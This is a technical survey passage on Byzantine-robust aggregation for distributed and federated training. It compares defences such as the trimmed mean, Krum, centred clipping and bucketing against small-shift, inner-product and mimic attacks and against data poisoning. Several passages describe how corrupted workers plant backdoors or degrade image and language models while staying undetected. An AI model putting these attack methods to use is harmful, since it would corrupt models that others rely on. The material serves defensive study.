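How useful this guarantee is therefore depends on how the operator divides the data. In the earlier data set with three kinds of examples, the heterogeneity was about 0.012 for random shards of 1,000 examples. If it stayed at that level throughout training, the trimmed mean's bound of 2.67 would ensure a final gradient no longer than about 0.36, compared with 4.3 at the start. If each worker had only one kind of example, the heterogeneity would be 12.4 and the limit on the final gradient's length would be 11.5. The guarantee would then be useless,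 because the gradient was already shorter than that before training.

Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when shards differ, any algorithm's error must be at least proportional to (f/n) · G². The trimmed mean achieves this rate when the corrupted fraction, f/n, stays clearly below half.

A short gradient means only that small changes to the parameters would barely change the honest workers' loss. The model could still be at a poor local minimum or at a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A short gradient also does not constrain the model's behavior on inputs absent from the honest workers' data, so the model could still contain a backdoor.

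Minibatches weaken the guarantee further because their noise adds to the spread among honest workers' gradients. In the earlier language-model example with eight workers, the spread is about 7.6 times the squared length of the full gradient. If one worker is corrupted, κ is at least 1/6 for any rule. The guaranteed upper bound on the error in a single round is then at least √(7.6/6), or about 1.1, times the length of the full gradient, which allows an error large enough to cancel the gradient entirely. Workers can reduce the noise by averaging their gradients over several rounds before the server combines them.

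Krum's original guarantee is even stricter, because Blanchard and colleagues require the full gradient to be longer than the typical noise in an honest update multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f. For eight workers with one corrupted, the factor is 4.4. The noise in the language-model example is 2.8 times the gradient's length, so the minibatches would have to be about 150 times as large to meet the condition. Even in less noisy training, the condition eventually fails, because the gradient shrinks near a minimum and the noise usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantee only that training reaches a nearly flat region.

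### Choosing f without knowing it

The trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan all need a value for f, the number of corrupted workers, which the operator does not know. If the server in the example wrongly assumes f = 1, the trimmed mean drops only one of the forged values and returns −1.26. MultiKrum keeps n − f = 6 updates and returns −0.82. Krum still happens to return a good value, 1.0. The two medians do not use f in their formulas, although their guarantees still depend on the true number of corrupted workers.

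Setting f too high wastes honest updates and may also rule out a method. The original Krum, for example, does not allow f = 3 with seven workers.

The number of corrupted workers can also change from round to round. Suppose 10% of all phones are compromised and the server draws 50 at random for each round. On average, five of them are compromised. If the server sets the limit at f = 10, the number of compromised phones will exceed it in about 0.9% of rounds, or about 28 times in 3,000 rounds. In any of those rounds, a large enough forged value could get through the trimmed mean and ruin the model. Clipping the length of every update, as described earlier, can limit the damage in these rounds.

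### Costs when nobody attacks

Robust rules slow training even when every worker is honest. Damaskinos and colleagues measured this with AggregaThor, a version of TensorFlow with robust aggregation. They trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers, with f = 4. Standard TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. MultiKrum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer.

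Damaskinos and colleagues attribute these delays entirely to the extra computation at the server, while the workers sat idle. Aggregation took 27% of the running time with MultiKrum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. The median took a larger share than MultiKrum even though it needs less computation in theory, which shows that running time depends heavily on the implementation. The share should fall for larger networks, because workers spend more time computing gradients.

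A rule that discards updates averages over fewer examples, so each step is noisier, which can be a further drawback when minibatches are small. With minibatches of 250 images, the median needed no more rounds than plain averaging, but with minibatches of 20 it never reached the same accuracy. Raising f makes MultiKrum and Bulyan faster to compute, because they process fewer updates, but also makes each step noisier. When Damaskinos and colleagues raised f from 1 to 4, MultiKrum learned slightly more slowly and Bulyan slightly faster.

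Memory can be a problem for large models. A server that computes a plain average can add each update to a running total and discard it. Most robust rules compare all the updates, so the server has to store them. For 50 workers and a billion parameters at two bytes each, the stored updates take up 100 gigabytes, though a group of servers can split the storage.

In return, the server can tolerate failures that would ruin an average. When one worker sent corrupted data in a test, standard TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor trained almost as well as it would have without the fault. Damaskinos and colleagues also made their rules handle infinite and undefined values, which faulty chips can produce. In another test, they let eight of the 19 workers use a fast network protocol that does not resend lost data. When the network dropped 10% of packets, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than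 six times as fast as TensorFlow did with a reliable protocol.

A robust aggregation rule offers no protection if workers can bypass it. Damaskinos and colleagues found that TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so one corrupted worker could have overwritten the shared parameters directly. They had to change TensorFlow to prevent this.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

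Federated learning often uses private data, and an update can reveal some of it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. In a common version, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random vector, called a mask. One worker adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. If two workers with updates of 0.7 and 0.9 share a mask of 40, the server receives 40.7 and −39.1. The server can't recover either update from these numbers, but their sum is the correct total, 1.6.

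This removes the information that robust rules need. In the example with seven workers, the server could recover only the sum of the updates, −14.9. It could not distinguish two workers sending −10 from all seven sending about −2.1, nor could it compute a median, sort the values or measure distances.

Even norm clipping is difficult when updates are hidden, because the server cannot measure their length and a corrupted worker will not shorten its own. Each worker can attach a cryptographic proof that its update is within the limit, but this requires more computation on every device. Alternatively, a program inside secure hardware could in principle decrypt the updates, apply a robust rule and release only the result, provided that the workers trust the hardware.

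The server can also use secure aggregation within small groups and apply a robust rule to the groups' averages. Smaller groups make the result more robust but give workers less privacy. Suppose ten of 50 workers are corrupted. In groups of two, they can affect at most ten of the 25 groups, which is few enough for a median. In random groups of five, each group has only a 31% chance of containing no corrupted worker, so about seven of the ten groups would be affected and the median would fail. But groups of two offer little privacy, because a worker that learns the group's total can subtract its own update to find its partner's.

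## Harm that fits within honest disagreement

Robust aggregation rules are built to stop forged updates that lie far from the honest ones. A corrupted worker can instead shift its update slightly in a harmful direction, while keeping it within the range an honest worker might send. If several corrupted workers shift their updates the same way in every round, the model can drift a long way even though no single update looks unusual.

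### The room that outlier rejection leaves

In the earlier example with seven workers, the five honest updates are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. Suppose the two corrupted workers each send 0.8 instead of −10.

| Rule | Result if both send −10 | Result if both send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.13 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.8 |
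| MultiKrum, five kept | 1.02 | 0.84 |

The plain average goes from the worst result to the best. Krum now picks a forged update, because the two values of 0.8 have close neighbours on both sides. MultiKrum keeps both forged updates and drops the honest 1.1 and 1.4. A stricter limit on distance would not help, because the honest 0.7 and 1.4 are farther from the honest average than 0.8 is, so any limit that excluded the forged updates would exclude them too.

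The robustness coefficient κ shows how much room a rule leaves, because it limits the squared error to κ times the honest spread. Let s be the square root of the honest spread, which is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. Taking square roots gives

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖ ≤ √κ · s.

Attackers can therefore move the result by up to √κ typical distances. Bareilles and colleagues note that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, so no rule eliminates this error. With 50 workers, the unavoidable worst-case error is 0.14 s if one is corrupted, 0.58 s if ten are and 1.41 s if 20 are. The proven limits for actual rules are higher, such as 1.63 s for the trimmed mean with ten corrupted workers.

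Such an error can easily go unnoticed in a large network because it can be spread across many parameters. In the earlier example with 100 million parameters, where s is about 10, shifting each parameter by only 0.00058 produces an error of 0.58 s.

### Why a small bias adds up

One such error would hardly matter, but a steady bias does harm over many rounds because it accumulates instead of partly cancelling as random errors do.

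If each honest worker's update to a parameter has standard deviation s, the average over 40 honest workers has a random error of s/√40, or about 0.16 s. Over T rounds, these errors typically add up to 0.16 s · √T, while a constant bias b adds up to bT. If b is only 0.05 s, the two totals are equal after ten rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the bias adds up to 50 s and the random error to about 5 s.

As in the earlier example of norm clipping, the parameter drifts until the honest gradient balances the bias b. If the loss is (μ/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and μ is the curvature, the parameter settles b/μ away from w*, and the loss there is b²/(2μ) above its minimum.

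Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this kind of damage is unavoidable for a whole class of methods. Let V be the variance of an honest update. For any method that ignores history, they show that there is a training problem on which the final loss stays above its minimum by an amount proportional to

(f/n) · V/μ,

however many rounds the server runs. A method ignores history if its result would be the same after someone shuffled the workers' names in every round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all belong to this class. The proof covers problems in which all workers draw from the same data, so random shards do not prevent the damage.

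### The experiments of 2019

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed in tests that small changes to updates can do harm. Earlier attacks and defences had assumed that an attacker must make large ones. The corrupted workers all reported the same vector, which differed slightly from a typical honest one in every parameter. Because the shards were random, these workers could estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates from their own data, without seeing those updates.

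Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a small shift does when all workers apply it, so that nothing dilutes it. Shifting every parameter by half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They expected this difference because workers agree less on a harder task, which makes half a standard deviation a larger shift.

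The next experiments compared aggregation rules. On MNIST, 12 of 51 workers were corrupted, and they shifted each parameter by 1.5 standard deviations. Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, 20% of workers were corrupted and the shift was one standard deviation.

| Rule | Fall in CIFAR-10 accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
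| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The falls must be relative to the original accuracy, since accuracy can't fall 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The last column is calculated on that basis. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. On MNIST, 12 forged updates among 51 move the average by 1.5 × 12/51, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Krum uses a single update, so if it picks a forged one, the model gets the full shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Bulyan's first step keeps 27 of the 51 updates, which may include all 12 forged ones. For each parameter, its second step averages only the three values closest to the median. The 12 forged values are identical, so if they are near the median, they could fill all three places.

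Averaging is still unsafe despite this result, because a single worker can control the average by sending a long enough vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could assign one worker to do this while the others stay hidden. Their experiments show that discarding updates has a drawback, because the server may throw away honest updates that would have diluted the forged ones.

The same method also planted backdoors. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the CIFAR-10 models trained with the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan assigned the attacker's chosen label to 81% to 95% of images with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary images was still 52% to 56%.

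A second attack of this kind, inner-product manipulation, followed in 2020. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. A small step against the aggregated vector lowers the loss only if that vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Corrupted workers therefore try to make this inner product negative by sending vectors that point against the honest average.

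These vectors can be short enough to look ordinary. In the earlier language-model example with eight workers, a typical honest update is 2.8 gradient lengths from the full gradient. A vector a tenth as long as the full gradient and pointing the opposite way is only 1.1 gradient lengths from it, so by distance it would look more trustworthy than most honest updates.

### Momentum at the workers

Averaging over time can expose a hidden bias, because honest noise changes from round to round and the bias does not. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that each worker do this averaging before it sends anything. Worker r keeps a running average of its gradients,

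mᵣ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵣ(t) + β · mᵣ(t−1),

and sends mᵣ(t) instead of gᵣ(t). The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade.

In this running average, the latest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, then (1 − β)β², and so on. If the noise in different rounds is independent and each gradient has variance V, the variance of mᵣ after many rounds is V times the sum of the squared weights:

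(1 − β)² · (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) · V = ((1 − β)/(1 + β)) · V.

For β = 0.9, the variance falls to 1/19 of its former value and the typical distance s falls to 23% of its former value. A shift that used to equal one standard deviation now equals 4.4 standard deviations, so the attacker must either stand out or make the shift less than a quarter as large.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) reports from earlier work that momentum at the server does not have this effect. Server momentum smooths the aggregated vector only after the aggregation rule has compared the noisy updates.

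Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with centred clipping, a rule that also uses history. The server starts from the previous round's result, v, and computes

F = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵣ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵣ − v‖).

Each worker can thus pull the result away from v by at most τ/n, however long its vector is. A slightly shifted vector is diluted as in a plain average. For workers with the same kind of data, the researchers proved that worker momentum with a suitable rule brings the gradient closer to zero as the number of rounds grows. Their guarantee for centred clipping itself is weak, because it covers at most 10% corrupted workers and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000.

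In practice the combination did better than the bound suggests. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. They corrupted five workers in most tests and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation. Momentum improved nearly all the rules they tried, and centred clipping nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack. Two years later, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* showed that attackers could redesign both the small-shift attack and inner-product manipulation to get around centred clipping. The rule measures every update from a reference point that the attackers also know, because the server has broadcast it.

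Li, Liu and Yi (2026) extend this idea in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* by applying the running average twice, which roughly halves the remaining variance when β is close to 1.

Worker momentum also depends on the same workers being corrupted throughout. If the corrupted set can change in every round, the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every method, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three workers that took turns being corrupted over 3,000 rounds. Training with worker momentum drifted toward poor solutions, because a worker's running average can still contain corrupted values after the worker becomes honest again.

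In the Gboard training run described earlier, the average phone took part in only about 2.3 of the 3,000 rounds, too few to build up a useful running average.

### When honest workers have different data

Momentum reduces minibatch noise but not lasting differences between shards. As a worker averages more of its gradients, the average approaches the gradient over its own shard, which may be far from the gradients over other shards.

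Such differences can make robust rules fail even if every worker is honest. If about half the workers send +1 and the rest send −1, the right answer is close to 0, but Krum must return +1 or −1, and so must the median if the number of workers is odd. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. The geometric median reached 98.6% accuracy with random shards, but only 82.6% when workers had different digits, because it mostly learned the most common ones. Plain averaging reached 98.8% in both cases.

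Random shards can cause the same trouble if minibatches are small and the noise is skewed. In their paper on momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values x ≥ 1 with probability density 3/x⁴, which have a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26. Adding more workers does not close this gap. Skewed noise is common in language data.

An attacker can exploit these weaknesses without sending anything abnormal. In a mimic attack, every corrupted worker copies the update of one honest worker, so that update counts several times. The server cannot identify the copies as harmful by their content, since an honest worker sent the same vector. The bucketing paper tested this attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them corrupted.

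| Rule | Accuracy with random shards | Accuracy with unlike shards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy, which makes the updates more alike before the server compares them. In every round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s′, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. If half the workers send +1 and half send −1, about half of all pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is usually 0.

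The expected squared distance between two honest inputs falls by a factor of s′, but the share of corrupted inputs can grow by the same factor. This is because one forged update contaminates its whole group, as in the earlier example of secure aggregation within groups. If ten of 50 workers are corrupted, dividing the workers into groups of three could leave ten of the 17 groups contaminated, and the defence would fail because most of its inputs would be corrupted. Bucketing is therefore most useful when few workers are corrupted.

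Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing because it makes updates more alike only on average. In an unlucky round, the shuffle can group similar updates and leave the differences as large as before, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to the mixed vectors.

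Suppose ten workers send five values of +1 and five of −1, and the server allows for f = 2. Each +1 becomes the average of five +1s and three −1s, which is 0.25, and each −1 becomes −0.25. Krum would then return 0.25 or −0.25, so its error would fall to a quarter of its previous size. The averaging requires computing the distance between every pair of updates, as Krum does.

### A limit that no rule can avoid

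When shards differ, better mixing and longer memory cannot remove all the harm, because the server may be unable to distinguish unusual data from an attack. The earlier argument for the lower limit on κ also applies to a whole training run.

Suppose n − f workers report the gradient w at every parameter value w, so the loss on their data is lowest at w = 0. The other f workers report w − a, so the loss on their data is lowest at w = a. There is no minibatch noise, and each worker follows the same rule throughout training.

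In one possible world, the f unusual workers are corrupted and the best parameter is 0. In another, they are honest with unusual data, and f of the other workers are corrupted. The best parameter for the honest workers is then af/(n − f). The server receives exactly the same messages in both worlds, so it must give the same answer, and that answer must be wrong by at least half of af/(n − f) in one of them. The heterogeneity in the second world is G² = a²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and in the first it is zero. Substituting G for a shows that no method can guarantee a squared gradient smaller than

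¼ · (f/(n − 2f)) · G².

The limit holds even if the server has unlimited rounds, perfect memory and unlimited computation. With 50 workers, ten of them corrupted, the limit is G²/12. For the earlier data set with three kinds of examples, no method can guarantee a final gradient shorter than about 1.0 if each worker has only one kind. With random shards of 1,000 examples, this minimum length falls to about 0.03.

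Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind in the bucketing paper, but they also prove that training can reach the exact optimum when the model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so the disagreement disappears as training approaches it.

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, March 2026) gives a guarantee of the same form for worker momentum with fixed-length steps. Every term in its error bound shrinks with more rounds except 4κG, where κ compares distances instead of squared distances.

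### Experiments from 2026

Bolatov and colleagues tested their method with 20 workers, three of them corrupted, and used nearest-neighbour mixing throughout. On MNIST, with the images sorted by digit before the split, the corrupted workers reversed the sign of their gradients. Fixed-length steps gave about 86% accuracy, against 82% or less for ordinary momentum methods. They also trained a character-level language model with 0.4 million parameters on Shakespeare's text. Under the small-shift attack of 2019, with a shift of one standard deviation, their method reached a perplexity of 10.6 to 10.7, compared with over 60 for an untrained model.

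The most detailed tests date from November 2026. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) combined worker momentum, bucketing in pairs and the geometric median with Muon, an optimiser that rebalances the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) and ViT-Tiny (5.4 million). The 25 workers had very uneven mixes of classes, and five were corrupted.

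One attack shifted every parameter by about 0.45 standard deviations against the honest average. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with Muon from 88.0% to 74.0%. With the next best optimiser, which uses only the sign of each entry, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 41.3%. Muon was still far more accurate under attack, but both optimisers lost 13 or 14 percentage points, so its advantage came mainly from better training in general. The damage was also uneven across classes, and Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

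Accuracy under attack was much lower when the shards differed more. When eight of 25 workers were corrupted and used inner-product manipulation, accuracy was 69.1% with very different classes on each worker, 86.9% with more even class mixes and 90.1% with nearly equal ones.

The researchers also varied the amount of worker momentum under the 0.45-standard-deviation attack. The second column uses the variance formula above.

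| β | Share of noise variance left | ResNet-18 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no momentum) | 100% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 82.7% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 74.0% |
| 0.97 | 1.5% | 51.0% |

A moderate amount of averaging helped, but too much was worse than none. This is probably because a long running average includes gradients computed at earlier parameters, which slows a run of only 500 rounds. But Bolatov and colleagues found that values from 0.9 to 0.99 worked best against reversed gradients on MNIST, so the best setting depends on the task and the attack.

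Malinovsky and colleagues repeated the comparison between averaging and a robust rule, the geometric median. Under their milder attacks, plain averaging of the buckets matched or beat the geometric median in all 12 comparisons, much as in 2019. They then let an attacker who controlled a fifth of the workers try four forged vectors in each round and send whichever moved the geometric median furthest in the wrong direction. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging, which is no better than guessing, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. The four vectors were all large, either shifts of several standard deviations or the average reversed and scaled up five times. Averaging is weakest against vectors like these, and the geometric median did better but still lost more than half its accuracy.

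In their language-model tests, an attacker gained little by sending updates outside the range of honest ones. They trained a 38-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, with seven honest and two corrupted workers, and combined the updates using the geometric median. The table gives the perplexity per byte of text.

| Optimiser at the server | No attack | Shift of 0.26 standard deviations | Shift of 7.9 standard deviations |
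|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.875 | 1.920 | 1.938 |
| AdamW | 2.268 | 2.345 | 2.358 |
| Plain gradient steps | 5.038 | 6.676 | 7.034 |

For all three optimisers, the small shift did at least 70% as much harm as a shift 30 times as large. The geometric median limited the effect of the large shift, as intended, but could do little about the small one. The harm was slight with Muon and AdamW and serious with plain gradient steps.

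Mouri and colleagues compared attacks on federated learning, including the 2019 attack, with 20% of workers corrupted. They call the 2019 attack ineffective against most defences. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it lowered accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points under the median, the trimmed mean and MultiKrum. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by 19 to 39 points under the same rules, so it remains a serious threat on harder tasks. Their own attack, in which the corrupted workers do not communicate, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 to 51 points under these rules.

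One defence, FLTrust, held up much better. It computes a reference gradient from a small trusted data set on the server and gives little weight to updates that point in other directions. Under the same attack, it lost about 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on Fashion-MNIST. The trusted data provides information that comparing workers with each other cannot, but Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is meant to work without any data on the server.

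### How realistic the tests are

Most of these experiments use small image classifiers and a large share of corrupted workers. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) tests five image data sets and assumes by default that 30% of workers are malicious. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) assumes that 20% of 1,000 workers are malicious and tests mostly on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similar data sets.

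Such shares are unrealistic for phones, as explained earlier, and the harm from hidden shifts falls quickly as the corrupted share shrinks. Under plain averaging, if a share f/n of the workers shift their updates by one standard deviation, the average is biased by f/n standard deviations. Near a minimum, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so by this estimate an attacker with 1% of the workers does 1/400 as much harm as one with 20%. The small losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured at realistic shares of compromised phones are consistent with this estimate.

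The objection is weaker for projects with few participants. If one of five hospitals or data centres is compromised, the attacker already controls 20% of the participants. Where anyone can join, the attacker's share depends on how many identities they can create.

The tests may also understate the danger, since each one tries only a handful of attacks. A defence that withstands those may still fail against a new attack designed for it, as the history of centred clipping illustrates. Malinovsky and colleagues describe their own results as checks of a mechanism on simulated workers, not as evidence of security in deployment.

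Model size could change the results in either direction. The largest model in these tests has 38 million parameters, about 1,900 times fewer than Covenant-72B. Honest updates in language-model training can be nearly perpendicular to one another, which lets an attacker hide a larger shift than in most image tasks. But the TinyStories results suggest that a good optimiser can keep the damage small, at least when the attacker wants only to raise the loss. A backdoor can work without raising the loss, so the perplexities and overall accuracies in the 2026 tests don't measure that risk.

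## Poisoned data compared with forged updates

Most guarantees in the last two sections hold even when a corrupted worker can send any vector. Many realistic attackers can only tamper with a worker's data, and a defence against them might be simpler or need less computation. How much weaker these attackers are depends on whether the harm is to training loss, to performance on new data or through backdoors.

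### Two constraints on the attacker

If an attacker can only poison a shard, each update must be a real gradient of the loss on some set of examples, and the attacker must choose those examples before training begins.

The first constraint limits both the length and the direction of an update. Peng and colleagues give an exact limit on length for softmax regression, a simple classifier that turns weighted sums of the inputs into class probabilities. An example's gradient is at most twice as long as its input vector, whatever label an attacker gives it. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, point out that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers. A network may have millions of parameters, so most possible updates are not the gradient of any image.

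The second constraint stops the attacker from reacting to new parameters. An attacker who forges updates can read the latest parameters and choose a new vector in every round. The gradient over a poisoned shard also changes with the parameters, but the loss function determines how.

### Similar guarantees for training loss

The result of Farhadkhani and colleagues mentioned earlier, that protection against Byzantine workers is also optimal against poisoned data, concerns the loss that training tries to minimise. They assume that heterogeneity is at most G², that gradients change at a limited rate, and that

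‖∇L_H(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ · (L_H(θ) − L*).

This inequality, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, L*. It rules out poor local minima and saddle points, which deep networks may have.

Under these assumptions, an attacker who poisons f shards can keep the final loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to

(f/n) · G²/μ.

The trimmed mean with worker momentum keeps the error to the same order even if the f workers forge their updates. A method designed only for poisoned data could therefore reduce the error further by at most a constant factor.

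The lower limit comes from the kind of argument in the previous section, where f unusual workers reported the gradient w − a. That is the true gradient of the loss (w − a)²/2, so an attacker can produce it by filling a shard with examples equal to a. The server then receives the same gradients that honest workers with unusual data would send.

With random shards, G² is small and the main cost is time. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the final error includes a term proportional to

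((1 + f)/n) · V/(με),

where V is the variance of single-example gradients within a shard. If ten of 30 workers have poisoned data, this term is 11 times as large as with none. The guarantee against forged updates has an extra factor of K/μ here, where K is the limit on how quickly gradients change. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for the class of losses they study.

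They also consider an attacker who poisons part of every shard. If f whole shards are poisoned and so is a share q of each remaining one, the error is of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + q · V/μ.

They conclude that poisoning whole shards does more harm when workers have very different data. With random shards, poisoning part of every shard does more harm. In the earlier data set with three kinds of examples, random shards of 1,000 examples had a heterogeneity of about 0.012, while V was 12.4. By the formula, poisoning all the data of 10% of the workers adds about 0.0012/μ to the error, and poisoning 10% of every shard adds 1.24/μ, apart from constants.

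### A gap on unseen data

Boudou and colleagues proved that forged updates can increase a model's generalisation error more than poisoned data can. This error is the difference between the model's loss on new examples and its loss on its training data.

One way to measure an algorithm's stability is to compare two models that the server trains on data sets differing in a single honest example. If the two models' losses on any possible example differ by at most ε on average, the algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, and its expected generalisation error is at most ε. Intuitively, a model that hardly depends on any one training example should do about as well on an example it has not seen.

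Their analysis uses the aggregation rule smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f updates, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and measures the variance in that direction. It then averages the updates in the group with the smallest such variance. In the earlier example with seven workers, two of which sent −10, SMEA keeps the five honest updates and returns 1.02. With 30 workers and f = 10, the server would have to compare about 30 million groups in every round, so the rule is mainly useful for theory. Boudou and colleagues chose it because its guarantee on training loss is the best possible, up to a constant.

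Their main results are for convex losses, which have no local minima apart from the global one. Let C be the maximum length of a gradient, γ the learning rate, T the number of rounds and s the number of examples per worker. With poisoned data, ε is at most

2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)s)),

and some poisoned data sets reach this order. If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can raise ε to at least

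γC²T · (1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f)) + 1/((n − f)s)).

The last term in each formula is the direct effect of changing one example, which would exist without any corrupted workers.

The proof needs only one parameter. Let the loss for an example z be zθ, so that its gradient is z, and let z lie between −1 and 1. Of the 30 workers, ten are honest and have only examples equal to 1, ten are honest and have only examples equal to −1, and ten are Byzantine and send 2. The honest average is 0. The 20 honest updates have a variance of 1, but the ten forged updates and the ten honest updates of 1 together have a variance of 0.25. SMEA therefore selects this group and returns its average, 1.5, so the parameter falls by 1.5γ in every round.

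If one example of one honest worker changes from 1 to 0, that worker's update drops slightly below 1. The Byzantine workers respond by sending an enormous number instead of 2. SMEA discards their updates and averages the honest ones, which gives almost zero, so the parameter barely moves. Changing one example therefore shifts the final parameter from −1.5γT to close to zero.

An update computed from a poisoned shard cannot equal 2 or depend on another worker's message, but poisoned data can still make SMEA unstable. Suppose ten honest workers have examples equal to 0, ten honest workers have examples equal to −1, and ten poisoned shards contain values just below 1. SMEA first keeps the workers at 0 and the poisoned ones, because values just below 1 are slightly closer to 0 than −1 is. Changing one example from 0 to −1 can make SMEA keep the honest workers at −1 instead of the poisoned ones.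 This moves the result from about 0.5 to about −0.5, a change of 1 per round, compared with 1.5 for the forged updates.

The table compares the growth rates in the two results. The last column gives the lower limit for Byzantine workers divided by the upper limit for poisoned data, including constants and assuming large shards.

| Workers | Corrupted | Poisoned data: f/(n − f) | Byzantine: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio of rates | Ratio with constants |
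|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 14 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 498 | 0.99 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 3.3 |

The proof guarantees only that ten Byzantine workers among 30 do 1.5 times as much harm as ten poisoned shards, although the rates alone suggest twice as much. A cleverer attack might do more. The gap becomes large only when there are many workers and almost half are corrupted.

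Stability only sets an upper limit on generalisation error, so Boudou and colleagues also constructed a case in which the two are proportional. Each worker has one example, and the generalisation error is exactly ε/(4(n − f)). In a simulation of this case with 15 workers, forged updates caused a larger error than the worst poisoned data with any number of corrupted workers from one to seven.

When fewer than a third of the workers are corrupted, the proven gap is small. With three of 30 workers corrupted, the constants give a ratio of about 1.1. Nobody has established whether a better attack could make the gap grow without limit in this range.

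These results are compatible with those of Farhadkhani and colleagues, who assume that workers draw fresh examples in every round, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. They also analyze only how accurately the server estimates the direction of each step, and poisoned data and forged updates can spoil that estimate equally. Boudou and colleagues instead fix the shards in advance and measure how much one example affects the result. Their worst case also requires honest workers to form two opposing groups, which random shards would rarely produce if each worker used its whole shard in every round.

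A worker can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing its data, that it computed an update from a data set it committed to before training. Boudou and colleagues point out that this would prevent forged updates but not poisoned data, so the server would still need a robust aggregation rule.

### When plain averaging does better

SMEA is unstable because one example can change which workers the server keeps, whereas a plain average keeps them all. Boudou and colleagues note that their stability bound for plain averaging is the same with poisoned data as without corruption. But with plain averaging, arbitrary poisoned data could still pull the model far off course.

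Peng and colleagues study a milder attack, label poisoning, in which some workers have false labels but genuine inputs. An example is a group of email users who mark spam as legitimate. Let δ = f/n be the share of poisoned workers, ḡ the average honest gradient and ḡ_P the average poisoned one. The plain average is

(1 − δ) · ḡ + δ · ḡ_P,

so it differs from ḡ by at most δA, where A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and ḡ. A Byzantine worker could make A as large as it liked, but the limit on softmax gradients shows that false labels cannot.

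Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and ḡ. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging leaves a squared gradient of order δ²A². No rule that treats all workers alike can guarantee less than the order of

δ² · min(A², ξ²).

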